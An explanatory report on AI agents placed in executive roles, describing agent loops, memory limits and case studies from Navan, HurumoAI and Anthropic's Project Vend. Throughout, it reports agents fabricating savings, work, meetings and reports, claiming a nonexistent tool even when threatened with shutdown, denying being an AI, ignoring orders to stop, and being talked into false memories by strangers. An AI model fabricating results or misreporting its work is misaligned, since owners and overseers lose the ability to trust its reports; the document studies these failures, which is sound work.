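# How AI agents fail when given whole executive jobs

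## What it means to give an AI agent an executive's job

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that other software runs in a loop, with tools and some form of memory, so that it can act over many steps. Most users give an agent a single task, such as fixing a fault in some code or booking a flight. Some founders, companies and researchers have instead given one agent all the duties and the title of a human post (a whole-role assignment). Agents have held the titles of chief financial officer and chief executive, and some firms now include agents on their organisation charts. Several agents in these roles have invented results, dropped instructions, drifted from the goal or stopped acting while the job was still going on.

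Those failures stem at least partly from how an agent works and what an executive job requires of it, so their resemblance to a bad employee's failings is a poor guide to their causes.

### How an agent works

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up whose other co-founders and employees were all agents. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he described an agent as a chatbot with some autonomy and a goal. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes more exactly the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A finance agent would run on the same kind of loop.

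In this invented example, a small software company spends €200,000 a month and appoints an agent as its finance chief. The owner gives it two standing orders: keep six months of costs (€1.2 million) in cash, and never borrow without the owner's approval. One week's work might go like this.

1. A timer wakes the agent on Monday at eight. The timer belongs to the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and prompts and decides when it runs.
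2. The harness assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will have to go on. It contains a role prompt ("You are the chief financial officer of..."), the owner's two orders, descriptions of the tools, notes from earlier weeks, and a line asking for the weekly cash check.
3. The harness sends the prompt to the model, and the model returns text. That text is either a final message or a request for a tool. Here it is a request for the bank balance.
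4. The harness carries out the request, and the bank's system returns €1,320,000.
5. The harness adds this result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again with the longer text. The model may now request the unpaid invoices, then the payroll, and each answer joins the prompt in the same way.
6. Eventually the model returns a message with no tool request in it: the company holds 6.6 months of costs and needs no action. The harness saves a note for next week and delivers the message to the owner, and the loop ends.

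Nothing runs between that message and the next trigger, which doesn't have to be a timer. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated software firm in which each agent watches a shared pool of messages and acts only once every document it depends on has arrived, so an agent never starts if one of those documents never comes.

A role prompt makes the agent an "executive", and it is ordinary text. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reprints one from ChatDev, another simulated software firm. It opens "You are Chief Executive Officer" and lists duties such as being "an active decision-maker on users' demands and other key policy issues". In *CAMEL*, an early framework for role-playing agents, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) express the idea as a formula, simplified here to $A \leftarrow F^{P}$, where *F* is the language model, *P* the prompt and *A* the resulting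 agent. With a different *P*, the same *F* becomes a stock trader or a programmer. Assigning the role therefore adds no knowledge of the company or accounting skill beyond what the model already had.

An agent's memory works differently from a person's. Every model has a context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it must hold both the prompt and the reply. Codex resends the whole history with each call, so the prompt keeps growing. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary. According to Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, agents in commercial use often exhaust their effective windows. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a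 tool that lets an agent write notes to files outside the window.

Each remedy requires choosing what to keep. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls these choices irreversible and acknowledges that it is difficult to know which tokens later turns will need. Even more is lost between sessions. VentureBeat quotes the company's engineers as writing that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". The invented finance agent therefore starts each session with only what the harness puts back into its prompt. It will still have the ban on borrowing if that is in the role prompt, but it will lose an exception the owner granted in a chat in March unless the exception was recorded in the notes.

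The harness can also cause or fix a failure. Anthropic's engineers found that one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so they added resets to the harness to prevent this. When they ran the same harness with the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets were unnecessary. A failure in one pairing of model and harness may not occur in another, so nearly every result about AI executives calls for caution.

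### What a finance chief does

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reduces a finance chief's job to rules so that it can be simulated. Two people with long experience in enterprise finance then checked that the simulated accounts were consistent. The result is an adequate list of what the job involves.

One duty is closing the books. The finance team reconciles its records of what the company earned, spent and owes, then produces an income statement, a balance sheet and a cash flow statement. Until then, the finance chief can see the bank balance and the raw records, but not the actual profit or the outstanding obligations. In the simulation, closing the books is the only way to get an accurate view of the company's finances, and it uses the one action the agent may take that month.

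Managing cash means checking the balance and projecting it forward, and the projection's accuracy depends on its assumptions. Raising capital means choosing between borrowing (debt) and selling shares (equity). Under the rules that Han and colleagues wrote, requests for debt succeed more often than requests for equity, but debt adds interest and repayments to every later month, while equity has no recurring cost. Either way, the money arrives one to six months after the request, so a finance chief who waits until cash is short has usually waited too long. The company receives between 70% and 100% of the sum requested. The interest rate on a loan depends on the market on the day the money arrives, so the borrower does not know it when asking.

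Each month, the simulated agent can only close the books, request funds or pass. These actions don't include reporting or signing, which are a large part of a real finance chief's job. Lenders, investors, the board and the tax authority act on the finance chief's reports, mostly without redoing the calculations. The finance chief's signature on accounts, payments and loan agreements gives them someone to hold responsible, and the law accordingly places duties on company officers.

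A single delegated task, such as matching March's bank statement against the ledger, is different from an executive's job. The task ends within the hour, and the instructions make clear what the finished work looks like. An accountant can check the answer the same afternoon, before anyone has relied on it.

The agent loop suits that sort of work. As Bolin explains, a turn always ends with a message to the user, which signals that the work is complete and returns control to the user. The work of keeping a company solvent is never complete. The simulation runs for 132 months, and an agent that ran once a week over that period would start about 570 times, each time from whatever its notes contained. Its duties would also be open-ended. The owner's two orders in the invented example don't mention payroll tax or the customer who brings in half the revenue, but the owner would still expect a finance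 chief to deal with both. Feedback on a bad decision can take half a year to arrive, and by then other people have based their own decisions on the reports.

### Five ways to fail

Fabrication is reporting facts, figures or completed work that do not exist. It is the form of hallucination (baseless output from a model) that matters most in a job. Suppose the bank's system fails to respond one Monday and the example agent reports a balance of €1,310,000 anyway. Even if the figure turns out to be close, it is a fabrication, because the agent never read the balance. A reader could detect this from a log of the agent's tool calls, but not from the report alone.

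A dropped instruction is an order that the agent received and could have followed but did not. For example, an agent told to ask the owner before borrowing accepts a lender's offer of €300,000 on easy terms without asking. If an agent told to keep six months of cash falls short because customers stop paying and no investor will buy shares, that is bad luck or bad planning, not a dropped instruction. When an instruction is dropped, it may still be in the prompt while the model's output goes against it, or a compaction may have removed it. The owner sees the same unauthorised loan in both cases, but only the second is straightforward to fix in the harness.

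An agent drifts when it moves away from its assigned goal over many steps. In January, for example, the agent counts an invoice as cash when the customer will pay it in two days. By March it counts every invoice due that month, and by June it counts signed contracts that nobody has invoiced. Each weekly report shows six months of cash, but the bank account holds three. No single week contains an obvious breach, so a manager who reads one report at a time will probably miss the drift.

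Stoppage occurs when the agent stops acting, or only passes, while the job still needs doing. For example, the company has 5.2 months of cash left and the figure is falling, but every Monday's message reads "monitoring the situation". Han and colleagues treat passing as sensible when the books have just been closed and the market is poor for fundraising, so identifying a stoppage requires knowing the state of the company as well as the agent's actions.

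Runaway activity is the reverse. The agent keeps acting or sending messages after the purpose is served or after being told to stop. For example, the owner approves a reminder to a customer who is late in paying, and the agent keeps sending daily reminders for three weeks after the customer pays.

One episode can combine several of these. If the agent takes the €300,000 loan and then writes in its monthly report that the owner approved it, a fabrication hides a dropped instruction. The five terms describe only conduct and don't imply that the agent meant to deceive or disobey anyone.

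### Where the practice came from

Researchers first gave language models company jobs to get better answers from them. The CAMEL framework, by Li and colleagues, paired two copies of GPT-3.5. One gave instructions and the other carried them out, so no human had to steer the conversation. In the main example, one copy plays a stock trader and directs the other, playing a Python programmer, to build a trading bot. Human judges preferred the pair's solution to a single direct answer in 76.3% of comparisons and preferred the single answer in 10.4%.

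Smaller versions of the later failures had already appeared. The assistant sometimes replied "I will..." and then did nothing. Some pairs kept thanking each other or saying goodbye indefinitely, in a few cases even after writing that they were in a loop. Li and colleagues responded with firmer prompts, a special word to mark the end of the task, and a limit of 40 messages, which stops a runaway conversation whatever the model produces.

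*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced executive roles, assigning models to act as chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. According to *Think-on-Process* (2024), the chief executive and chief technology officer agents discuss the product during the design phase. The roles seemed to improve the software. When Qian and colleagues removed them from the prompts, the software quality score fell from 0.3953 to 0.2212, the largest drop from any component they removed.

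That result leaves open whether a model can hold a chief executive's post. The examples that Qian and colleagues give of helpful role text are hints about the work, such as telling a programmer to prefer graphical interfaces or a reviewer to look carefully for bugs, so they suggest only that it helps to describe a task well. ChatDev's chief executive agent also held the role only briefly, since the system took 148 seconds on average to produce a piece of software. Qian and colleagues judged the technique better suited to prototypes than to complex real-world applications, and warned that agents might fill a program with placeholder data where it should have consulted a database.

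MetaGPT, from the same year, assigned agents the roles of product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer. Hong and colleagues made these agents follow written procedures and exchange structured documents instead of conversing, partly to stop one agent's hallucinations from spreading to the next. The ChatDev and MetaGPT papers each report that their own framework beat the other, so their comparisons are weak evidence of which design is better. Agents still have job titles in later work such as *OrgAgent* (2026), which divides problem-solving among a chief executive, a chief technology officer and a chief operating officer, with other agents to draft and review.

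Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian about a betting pool among Altman's friends who run technology companies. They were betting on "the first year that there is a one-person billion-dollar company", meaning a founder who reaches that valuation without hiring anyone. OpenAI sells the models that such a founder would need, so Altman had an interest in the prediction. The idea gave role prompts a more ambitious purpose. ChatDev used job titles to write better software, but a founder with no employees needs software to do the finance chief's job month after month.

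### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on how agents perform in these jobs comes from several kinds of sources, suited to different questions. First-hand accounts by people who appointed agents record real consequences, including some that no experimenter would have thought to test for, but the tellers choose what to include and there is seldom anything to compare their accounts with. A real shop run by an AI manager adds actual customers and money, though it is still one business. Researchers who simulate a company can run it many times with many models and compare the results with a baseline, which is the score of a human or a simple fixed rule on the same test. This gives them failure rates for a world whose rules they wrote. Laboratory experiments on a single failure are the best way to find its cause, but they leave out most of the job. A survey of managers that includes a randomised experiment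 measures the people who check an agent's work, so it helps show whether anyone would catch a fabricated balance, but not how often an agent would report one.

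## First-hand accounts from people who appointed AI executives

Two detailed accounts of agents in executive posts date from 2025. Ilan Twig, co-founder and chief technology officer of the business-travel company Navan, built a virtual finance chief and caught it reporting a saving that did not exist. Evan Ratliff, a journalist whose company had AI agents as co-founders and employees, spent months working with its chief executive, technology chief and several others. Both men were telling stories to an audience, and although Ratliff called his company an experiment, neither made a controlled comparison. Still, they describe what they asked for, what the agents produced and how they noticed the problems in enough detail to test their explanations.

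### Navan's virtual finance chief

Navan uses AI to reduce what companies spend on business travel. Its cofounder Twig, a software engineer, wanted an AI finance chief he could try ideas on. In *Navan cofounder challenged his agentic AI to a ‘deadly’ game*, Hetzner (2025) recounts what Twig told a Fortune conference in London. Twig asked the agent for five ways to save on travel that a human would not think of. The first answers were promising, but the agent then proposed a measure that would have raised costs by $500,000.

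Twig turned the task into a game, announcing a penalty of 15 tokens for each suggestion that increased travel spending and a reward of 10 for each correct one. The agent kept failing. He then warned it of "deadly serious" consequences if it did not find a saving, and it produced one worth half a million dollars.

He was about to put the proposal into production when he looked at it again and recognised the measure that had raised costs. The agent had multiplied the earlier formula by minus one, so the loss appeared as a gain of the same size.

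The agent made up that saving. Hetzner's remark that the AI at one point "stopped working as planned" refers to the costly proposal; the agent was still answering. It was a finance chief mostly in name, since in Hetzner's account Twig asks it one kind of question and reads the answers himself. The case is therefore closer to a single delegated task than to a whole executive job. Those conditions make errors easier to catch, but Twig still nearly missed the false figure and noticed it only because he knew the method. If the agent had attached the same invented saving to an unfamiliar method, he would have had to redo the calculation to find the error.

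### Whether the agent lied

Twig concluded that language models understand what a lie is, know when to use one, and will lie to avoid losing. His AI finance chief fits that description only if it had registered that the measure cost money and said it saved money in order to deceive him. The agent plainly did say this, and it had probably registered the cost, because it had produced the earlier figure itself. The only evidence that it meant to deceive him is that it claimed the false saving after the threat.

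A simpler explanation doesn't assume intent. A language model produces text that fits its prompt, and by this stage the prompt probably contained a demand for a saving, a threat attached to any other result, and a calculation whose result had the wrong sign. As Hetzner tells it, Twig never gives the agent an acceptable way to say it found nothing. Reusing the calculation with the sign reversed was about the smallest change that would satisfy the demand.

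Another possible explanation is a simple sign error. An analyst can express the effect of a measure as a change in spending (new cost minus old cost) or as a saving (old cost minus new cost), which has the opposite sign. A model that mixes up the two will turn a loss into a gain by accident. The switch came straight after a threat, which counts against this explanation, but a single event could be a coincidence.

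A few simple tests would have helped. Twig could have added a line saying that "no saving found" carried no penalty. If the agent had still flipped the sign, the simpler reading would have been much less plausible. He could have given the same method to a fresh session, without threats, to see whether the model could tell that the method cost money. Running the threatening prompt and a neutral one 50 times each would have shown whether the threat had any effect. Laboratory researchers who study invented results make such comparisons, but Twig was trying to cut travel costs.

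In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff says that people can't know how much of an agent's behaviour is staged unless they have seen its prompt, because small changes in wording alter the behaviour so much. This warning applies to Hetzner's article, which quotes only fragments of what Twig typed. One is a threat of deadly consequences, which is itself a strong cue.

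The simpler reading assumes less, so it is the better one until there is more evidence. The agent is no more reliable on this reading, since the saving was still false, but the remedy may be easier. Before trying to make an agent honest, an employer can check that its instructions allow it to report failure.

### The arithmetic of the token game

Twig's scheme would have been a poor one even for an employee who wanted tokens. If a suggestion is right with probability *p*, the expected payment for making it is

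$$10p - 15(1-p) = 25p - 15$$

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.6. Someone whose ideas work half the time would expect to lose 2.5 tokens on each, or 12.5 on the five that Twig wanted, and would do better to say nothing. He had also asked for ideas that no human would think of, and unusual ideas are probably less likely than most to be right.

The scheme's second flaw is that Twig himself had to decide which suggestions were right. Suppose an employee earns 10 tokens when he accepts a false saving and loses 15 when he catches it. The employee then gains on average by inventing savings if Twig's chance of catching each one is below 40%. An employee who took the rules literally would therefore have had reason to fabricate savings if Twig was too rushed to check them carefully.

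Nothing in the story suggests that the model made such a calculation. Tokens are units of text, and a model has no account to keep them in. AI developers do use numerical rewards during training, where the scores change the model itself, but Twig's promise only added a sentence to the model's prompt. That can change a reply, though this sentence mostly repeated that Twig wanted savings, which the agent's instructions already made clear.

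### HurumoAI and its staff

Ratliff had previously co-founded a magazine and software business and raised venture capital for it. He disliked managing people and left when the company was sold. Early in 2025 he heard talk of a one-person, billion-dollar start-up and decided to see what it was like to have agents as colleagues. He began building in June with Maty Bohacek, a Stanford undergraduate who does AI research.

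Ratliff's company, HurumoAI, had two AI agents as co-founders and three as employees. In Pioneers of AI's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*, he lists their roles. An agent he named Kyle Law was chief executive, and the other co-founder, Megan Flores, ran sales and marketing. Ash handled technology and product, and Jennifer was head of human resources and "Chief Happiness Officer". Tyler was in sales but mostly had no work because the company had nothing to sell.

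Press accounts differ on who was in charge. Futurism's *AI From Accounting* describes Ratliff as the only human involved and the one making the decisions, while Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, focuses on the agents. By Ratliff's own account, Kyle was chief executive and Ratliff was a silent co-founder. At one point he decided to dismiss Kyle and promote Megan. When he raised this by phone, the Megan agent replied that it wasn't sure it was ready, and it often ended such calls by citing a nonexistent meeting. In January and February 2026, Ratliff was still referring to Kyle as the chief executive. Futurism's description of who held authority is more accurate, though, because Ratliff decided what Kyle worked on and could rewrite its memory.

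Most of this ran on Lindy AI, a commercial platform for building agents. Ratliff and Bohacek connected it to other services so the agents could use email, Slack, phone and video. In Shell Game's *Launch* (2026), the last episode of his podcast series about the company, Ratliff says they had "stumbled into" paying Lindy nearly $1,000 a month. He changed the underlying models often. He came to prefer recent versions of Claude, especially Opus 4.5, for conversation, and used cheaper models for small decisions such as whether an email needed a reply.

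### Invented work and a contaminated memory

An agent once phoned Ratliff to report that the team had done user testing and had 200 users. Neither claim was true. He told Scientific American that agents routinely called him unprompted to describe a day's work they had never done. He estimated that about 10% of what the agents told him was "completely made-up," though he didn't claim to have counted.

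Some invented details lasted because of how Ratliff and Bohacek built the agents' memory. Each agent had a Google document that recorded everything it had said and done, and the software consulted it before each new conversation. Ratliff had given Kyle only a brief role, roughly that of a start-up person thinking about co-founding a company. When he asked Kyle on the phone to say more about itself, the model supplied a degree from Stanford and jobs at two earlier start-ups, one of them in financial technology, none of which was in the prompt. The system then wrote the conversation into "Kyle's memory", and the next time somebody asked, the agent found Stanford in its records and repeated it. The system added that conversation to the document too. By early 2026, Ratliff thought the document was about 300 pages long.

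Checking a log of the agent's tool calls will catch a bank balance that it reported without looking up, but not a false statement that it read from its memory file. In that case, the log shows that the agent consulted its records and reported them accurately, because the fabrication happened weeks earlier, in a conversation nobody thought to check. Ratliff ended up periodically deleting falsehoods from the files, which by then were hundreds of pages long.

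The same loop could exaggerate details Ratliff had written himself. Kyle's role text mentioned being up at six and checking the markets. Kyle began to describe itself as a "rise and grind" type, each mention added another entry to the file, and soon it was bringing the subject up constantly. Outsiders could also add false memories. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that when a stranger claimed to remember a trip they had taken together, the agents believed it "every time". The agent would agree and add details, and the false friendship would stay in its records. It might then tell the stranger private company information. Ratliff's agents had little worth stealing, but an AI finance chief with the same weakness could be persuaded to trust a fraudulent supplier.

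The agents also failed to recall established facts. Soon after the founders had settled on the company's name, Megan told Ratliff that it was still considering "DataSync". The shared memory file did not exist yet, so nothing an agent learned by email carried over to the phone. The file solved that problem, but recall remained patchy. Neither Ratliff nor Bohacek could tell which part of a long document an agent would draw on, and Kyle occasionally denied being an AI even though its file said it was one. Ratliff could write in the file that the agent had made a mistake and must never repeat it, which he told Pioneers of AI "sort of works".

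### Starting the agents and stopping them

At first Ratliff and Bohacek thought the agents might build the whole company by themselves in a week, or even in five minutes. Instead the agents sat idle until Ratliff set up triggers for them, such as emails, Slack messages and calendar alerts. The harness caused the idleness, though to an owner it looks like a stoppage. Rana el Kaliouby, the host of Pioneers of AI, complained to Ratliff that the agents would promise something by Monday and then nothing would happen. The harness helps explain this too, because an agent that makes a promise in a chat won't start the work on Monday unless something schedules it.

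Stopping the agents was just as hard. Because a message from one agent triggered the others, a conversation could keep going on its own. The best-known case began on Slack, with talk of a company off-site. The agents started discussing hikes and kept replying to each other until they had used up their Lindy credits. As far as Ratliff can tell, such exchanges would otherwise continue indefinitely. Flo Crivello, Lindy's chief executive, later told him the incident was hilarious and offered him a refund, which Ratliff declined.

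Telling an agent to stop did not always help. Pioneers of AI played a recording of a three-way phone call in which Ratliff orders Kyle to stop interrupting. Kyle thanks him and keeps talking. When Ratliff repeats the order, Kyle says it is stopping, promises not to interrupt again and asks what is next on the agenda. Part of the reason, Ratliff explains, is that the agents received the call as text, without voices, and could not tell who was speaking. The set-up probably also made the agents reply to every remark, including an order to be quiet, so Kyle broke the order by acknowledging it.

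Taking the decision away from the model worked. Bohacek wrote a script that gave each agent a fixed number of turns in a meeting and ended the meeting at once if any agent exceeded it. Li and colleagues' message limit for their pairs of models worked the same way.

A different kind of runaway began when Ratliff logged into Megan's email from his phone, which set off a security alert. Megan contacted Kyle about it without being told to, which impressed Ratliff. The two agents then talked by phone, concluded that the company had been breached, and told everyone to change their passwords. A human colleague would first have asked whether anyone had just logged in. Suggestions from the public caused similar trouble. If Ratliff gave the agents the means to act on product ideas, they acted on whatever came in, without judging whether it was worth doing. Sorting the ideas through the agents took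 him longer than doing it himself.

### A human employee under an AI manager

Ratliff also hired a human intern, Julia, on a part-time, paid contract to do social media work for HurumoAI. An agent with a video avatar interviewed the candidates, who all knew that they would be working with AI. Julia reported to Megan and dealt only with agents.

Julia's manager, Megan, forgot things. Julia had to repeat what she had just said, and if Megan asked her to do something, Megan might have no record of the request the next day. Megan was also too easy to satisfy. According to Ratliff, Julia could say that she had finished a piece of work, and Megan would thank her, look for it, fail to find it and not follow up. After Julia left the company, Megan mistakenly messaged her about a Monday holiday that had fallen two weeks earlier, and that message was part of the reason Julia came back.

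HurumoAI paid her for very little work. Bohacek guesses that she understood the models' weaknesses and exploited them. Ratliff is less sure, because she never spoke to him. He points out that the agents had told her things that weren't true and had failed to send what they promised, so she may have been waiting for a reason to start. Either way, the agent failed as a supervisor, because it accepted a report that work was finished without requiring the work itself. Ratliff blames the way developers train chatbots to please whoever is talking to them, which suits an assistant much better than a boss.

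### What HurumoAI built, and with how much help

The company did produce a web app for procrastinators, called Sloth Surf. The user describes the videos or posts they were about to waste time on, and an agent looks at them instead and emails a summary. The agents chose the name, and Ratliff says they wrote all the code. The app went into public testing in early November 2025 with a couple of hundred users and passed 2,000 by the middle of the month.

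Much of that growth probably came from Ratliff's own podcast about HurumoAI, which released its first episode around then. He says the show was great for the company. Downloads of a separate podcast made by the agents had stayed in the dozens, but reached 5,000 within a month. A start-up whose founder didn't have a popular show would not have had that help.

Ratliff also had human help with the product. Bohacek built the memory system and the meeting script, and the two spoke every week, usually about whatever had gone wrong. Ratliff wrote the prompts, set the triggers, cleaned the memories and exchanged thousands of emails with his staff. The agents failed less often as he learned which prompts and triggers caused problems. By launch they were better at resisting strangers who told them to ignore their instructions, and when someone reported a bug, they would schedule a call and phone the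 person. Some of the improvement came from Ratliff's management, so another owner with the same software might have had worse or better results.

Kyle's main assignment as chief executive was to raise money, and it did the clerical part well. It searched the web for investors interested in AI, put more than a hundred of them into a spreadsheet with their email addresses, and wrote to them. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that an agent could do all this in 15 minutes. Some of the addresses were wrong, but he thinks a human assistant would also have gotten some wrong. A few investors wrote back, and all of them declined.

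The meetings went badly. One investor asked whether the founder was on the call. Kyle could have said yes but replied that the image appeared to be completely black. The investor said he had set the time aside for a founder and left. Another investor asked where Kyle was calling from, and Kyle described a cosy office in the Bay Area with a lamp from Argentina. When she asked whether it was an AI, Kyle cheerfully said yes, and she soon hung up. Crivello, who had asked to speak to one of Lindy's top users, was appalled to find an agent on the line and ended the meeting. He later told Ratliff that he hadn't realised Kyle was built on his product. HurumoAI had raised no money by the time Ratliff spoke to Scientific American.

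### Founders who say it works

People who run companies also report agents doing executive work successfully. Lazzaro (2026) reported in Fortune that Zeb Evans, chief executive of ClickUp, a productivity-software company valued at $4 billion, told his 1,300 employees to work through questions with an agent trained to stand in for him before messaging him. Evans admits that they found the policy jarring, and says it is meant to make people comfortable turning to agents by default. Staff could meet that goal even if the agent gave answers that Evans would never have given. Putting a sample of the same questions to both would show whether their answers differ. Evans also remains chief executive, so he keeps all the responsibility while the agent handles some of his conversations.

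SaaStr, a company that publishes advice and runs events for software founders, describes connecting an agent to its bill-payment and bookkeeping systems. The agent mostly reads data from them, though it can make some changes when someone explicitly asks. When a colleague wanted to move a bill to a different ledger account, it replied that it could not and told her to log in and do it herself. SaaStr calls this restraint a feature. The arrangement is sensible but far from giving an agent the finance chief's job, because a person still makes the entries that matter. The agent also overestimated the paperwork needed to connect one of the systems because it relied on the supplier's outdated help pages. That error did no harm, but relying on an outdated document would matter more in a tax filing.

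Lindy emails customers an estimate of how much time its agents have saved them. One week, it credited Ratliff's team with saving 21 hours and 40 minutes across 326 tasks, or about four minutes a task. Ratliff considers the method debatable. Even if the estimate is right, a useful figure would subtract the time he spent on prompts, false reports and memory files. He gives no total for that time.

The people with the highest hopes for AI-run companies often concede that the technology isn't ready. Crivello told Ratliff that he is working towards replacing employees with agents, but that the technology can't yet run an entire company. He thought it might take between one and three years. According to Shell Game, a start-up named the General Intelligence Company of New York raised $8.7 million to build tools for the one-person, billion-dollar company. The company conceded in its announcement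 that "you still can't use AI to actually run a business", and promised to demonstrate a software company run entirely by agents during 2026. Ratliff sees no reason why a successful one-person company couldn't be months away. He expects its founder to be a programmer directing coding agents, without an AI head of human resources.

### How much weight the accounts can bear

A single honest account can prove that a failure is possible. An agent with a finance title reversed the sign of a loss, and agents reported user tests that never took place. Estimating how often such failures happen would also require counting the agents' true reports, which nobody did. Ratliff could have counted them at HurumoAI, since he taped the calls and kept the emails, but he was choosing material for a podcast.

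Good experiences have the same limitation. Suppose an owner reads a weekly report from an AI finance chief for 50 weeks and finds nothing wrong. If 6% of such reports contained a fabrication, independently of one another, the chance of 50 clean reports would still be about 4.5%. So a year without trouble only makes rates much above 6% unlikely, and only if the owner would have noticed every fabrication. Twig nearly missed a fabrication that reused a method he already knew.

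The narrators also have interests in how these events are told. Twig's company sells AI services, and he was giving a conference audience a good story. Evans sells software, and Crivello sells AI agents. According to Shell Game, the show has no financial ties to the AI companies whose products it used, but Ratliff needed episodes, and he said part of him wanted his agent Kyle to mess up the interview with el Kaliouby for the sake of the story. He also gave his agents names, faces and pasts because companies were selling agents that way, and those personas gave the models more details to invent.

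None of this would be easy to repeat today. Hetzner doesn't name the model used for Twig's finance chief, though that model was available by May 2025. Ratliff kept switching models while the company was running, and sometimes used more than one for a single email. Even a complete count of Kyle's false statements would therefore reflect a changing mix of 2025 models, two people's prompts and a 300-page Google document.

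## A real shop run by an AI manager and an AI chief executive

Project Vend left a fuller record than Twig's finance chief or Ratliff's company. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents by having them run businesses, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The goods, customers and money were real. The operators named the models they used and could read the agent's messages and notes afterwards. They later appointed a second agent as the shop's chief executive, so the project also provides evidence on whether one agent can supervise another.

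### The shop and its first manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of the shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the nickname Claudius. Its instructions were to act as the owner of a vending machine and make a profit by stocking popular products, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, reordered goods and answered customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees.

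Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout, talk to customers on Slack and email Andon Labs to hire people for physical work such as restocking. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would have overflowed its context window. Its emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs instead, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Andon Labs had earlier tested models on a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, and wanted to see how the results carried over to a physical one.

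Claudius did some of the work well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. It also followed a customer's suggestion to sell special items by pre-order, and it refused requests for harmful substances.

### How the shop lost money

For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into a made-up account on Venmo, an American payment app. This was worse than a wrong figure in a report, because a customer who followed the instruction would not have paid the shop.

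Another customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions, and so passed up a profit of about $85 before shipping costs.

A purchase of tungsten cubes, which are small and very heavy blocks of metal, caused the steepest fall in the shop's net value. An employee jokingly asked for one, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, then bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid.

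Claudius also gave Anthropic employees 25% off, though they made up 99% of its customers. If they spent about as much as everyone else, the discount cut the shop's revenue by nearly a quarter, and an item needed a list price a third above its cost to break even when sold at a discount. When an employee pointed out how many customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. It also reports that memory was a serious problem, though better notes would have helped here only if Claudius had lost track of its plan.

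The shop lost money overall, and Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius for the job.

### The manager in a blue blazer

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, which had no employee of that name. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff.

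On 1 April, Claudius wrote in its notes that it had met with security staff, who explained that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Claudius repeated the explanation to employees and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic doesn't know what started or ended the episode. It notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive, such as Claudius using Slack when its instructions described email, but that doesn't explain the blazer. Claudius's prompt had said it was a digital agent, so it had the correct information throughout, as Ratliff's Kyle did when it denied being an AI. The ending would also worry an employer, because Claudius recovered through a second fabrication, and the false meeting went into the notes it relied on for later work.

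### The same faults in other models

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies and run them on six models. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales at more than $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. Some agents gave discounts against explicit instructions.

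One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1, including $50 of store credit. A customer asked for 1,000 of those credits for $1,000, and the agent let him pay with the credit he was buying, which left him with nearly $49,000 to spend. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent compared its $40 of revenue with the cost of the goods, about $493,345, only when someone asked whether the business could afford the offer. Nothing had required it to make that comparison before it made the offers. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders.

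The record includes the reasoning that some models wrote before answering, which helps with a question that Twig's story left open. Andon Labs asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which didn't exist. The model wrote in its reasoning that it had no such file and couldn't send email. It then answered with a link, a summary of the findings and a claim to have emailed the document. Missing information can't explain this fabrication, because the model had just written down the facts. The reasoning also doesn't mention any benefit to the model from misleading anyone, and it repeatedly returns to what the user had asked for.

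Another agent, running on GPT-5, claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts that it did not have. When questioned, it gave the tool's name and a list of inputs. When a staff member threatened to replace its model or shut it down, it offered to stop using the tool but did not admit that it had no such tool. According to Andon Labs, in nearly all the deception it found, an agent invented something to satisfy the person it was talking to.

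### A chief executive for the shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, reports the results of the second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and it had a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash that served as chief executive. Anthropic wanted Cash to press Claudius to perform and to curb the discounts and gifts of the first phase. Cash had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report to Cash on a Slack channel. In one message, Cash ordered that all financial decisions have its approval and that no product have a margin below 50%.

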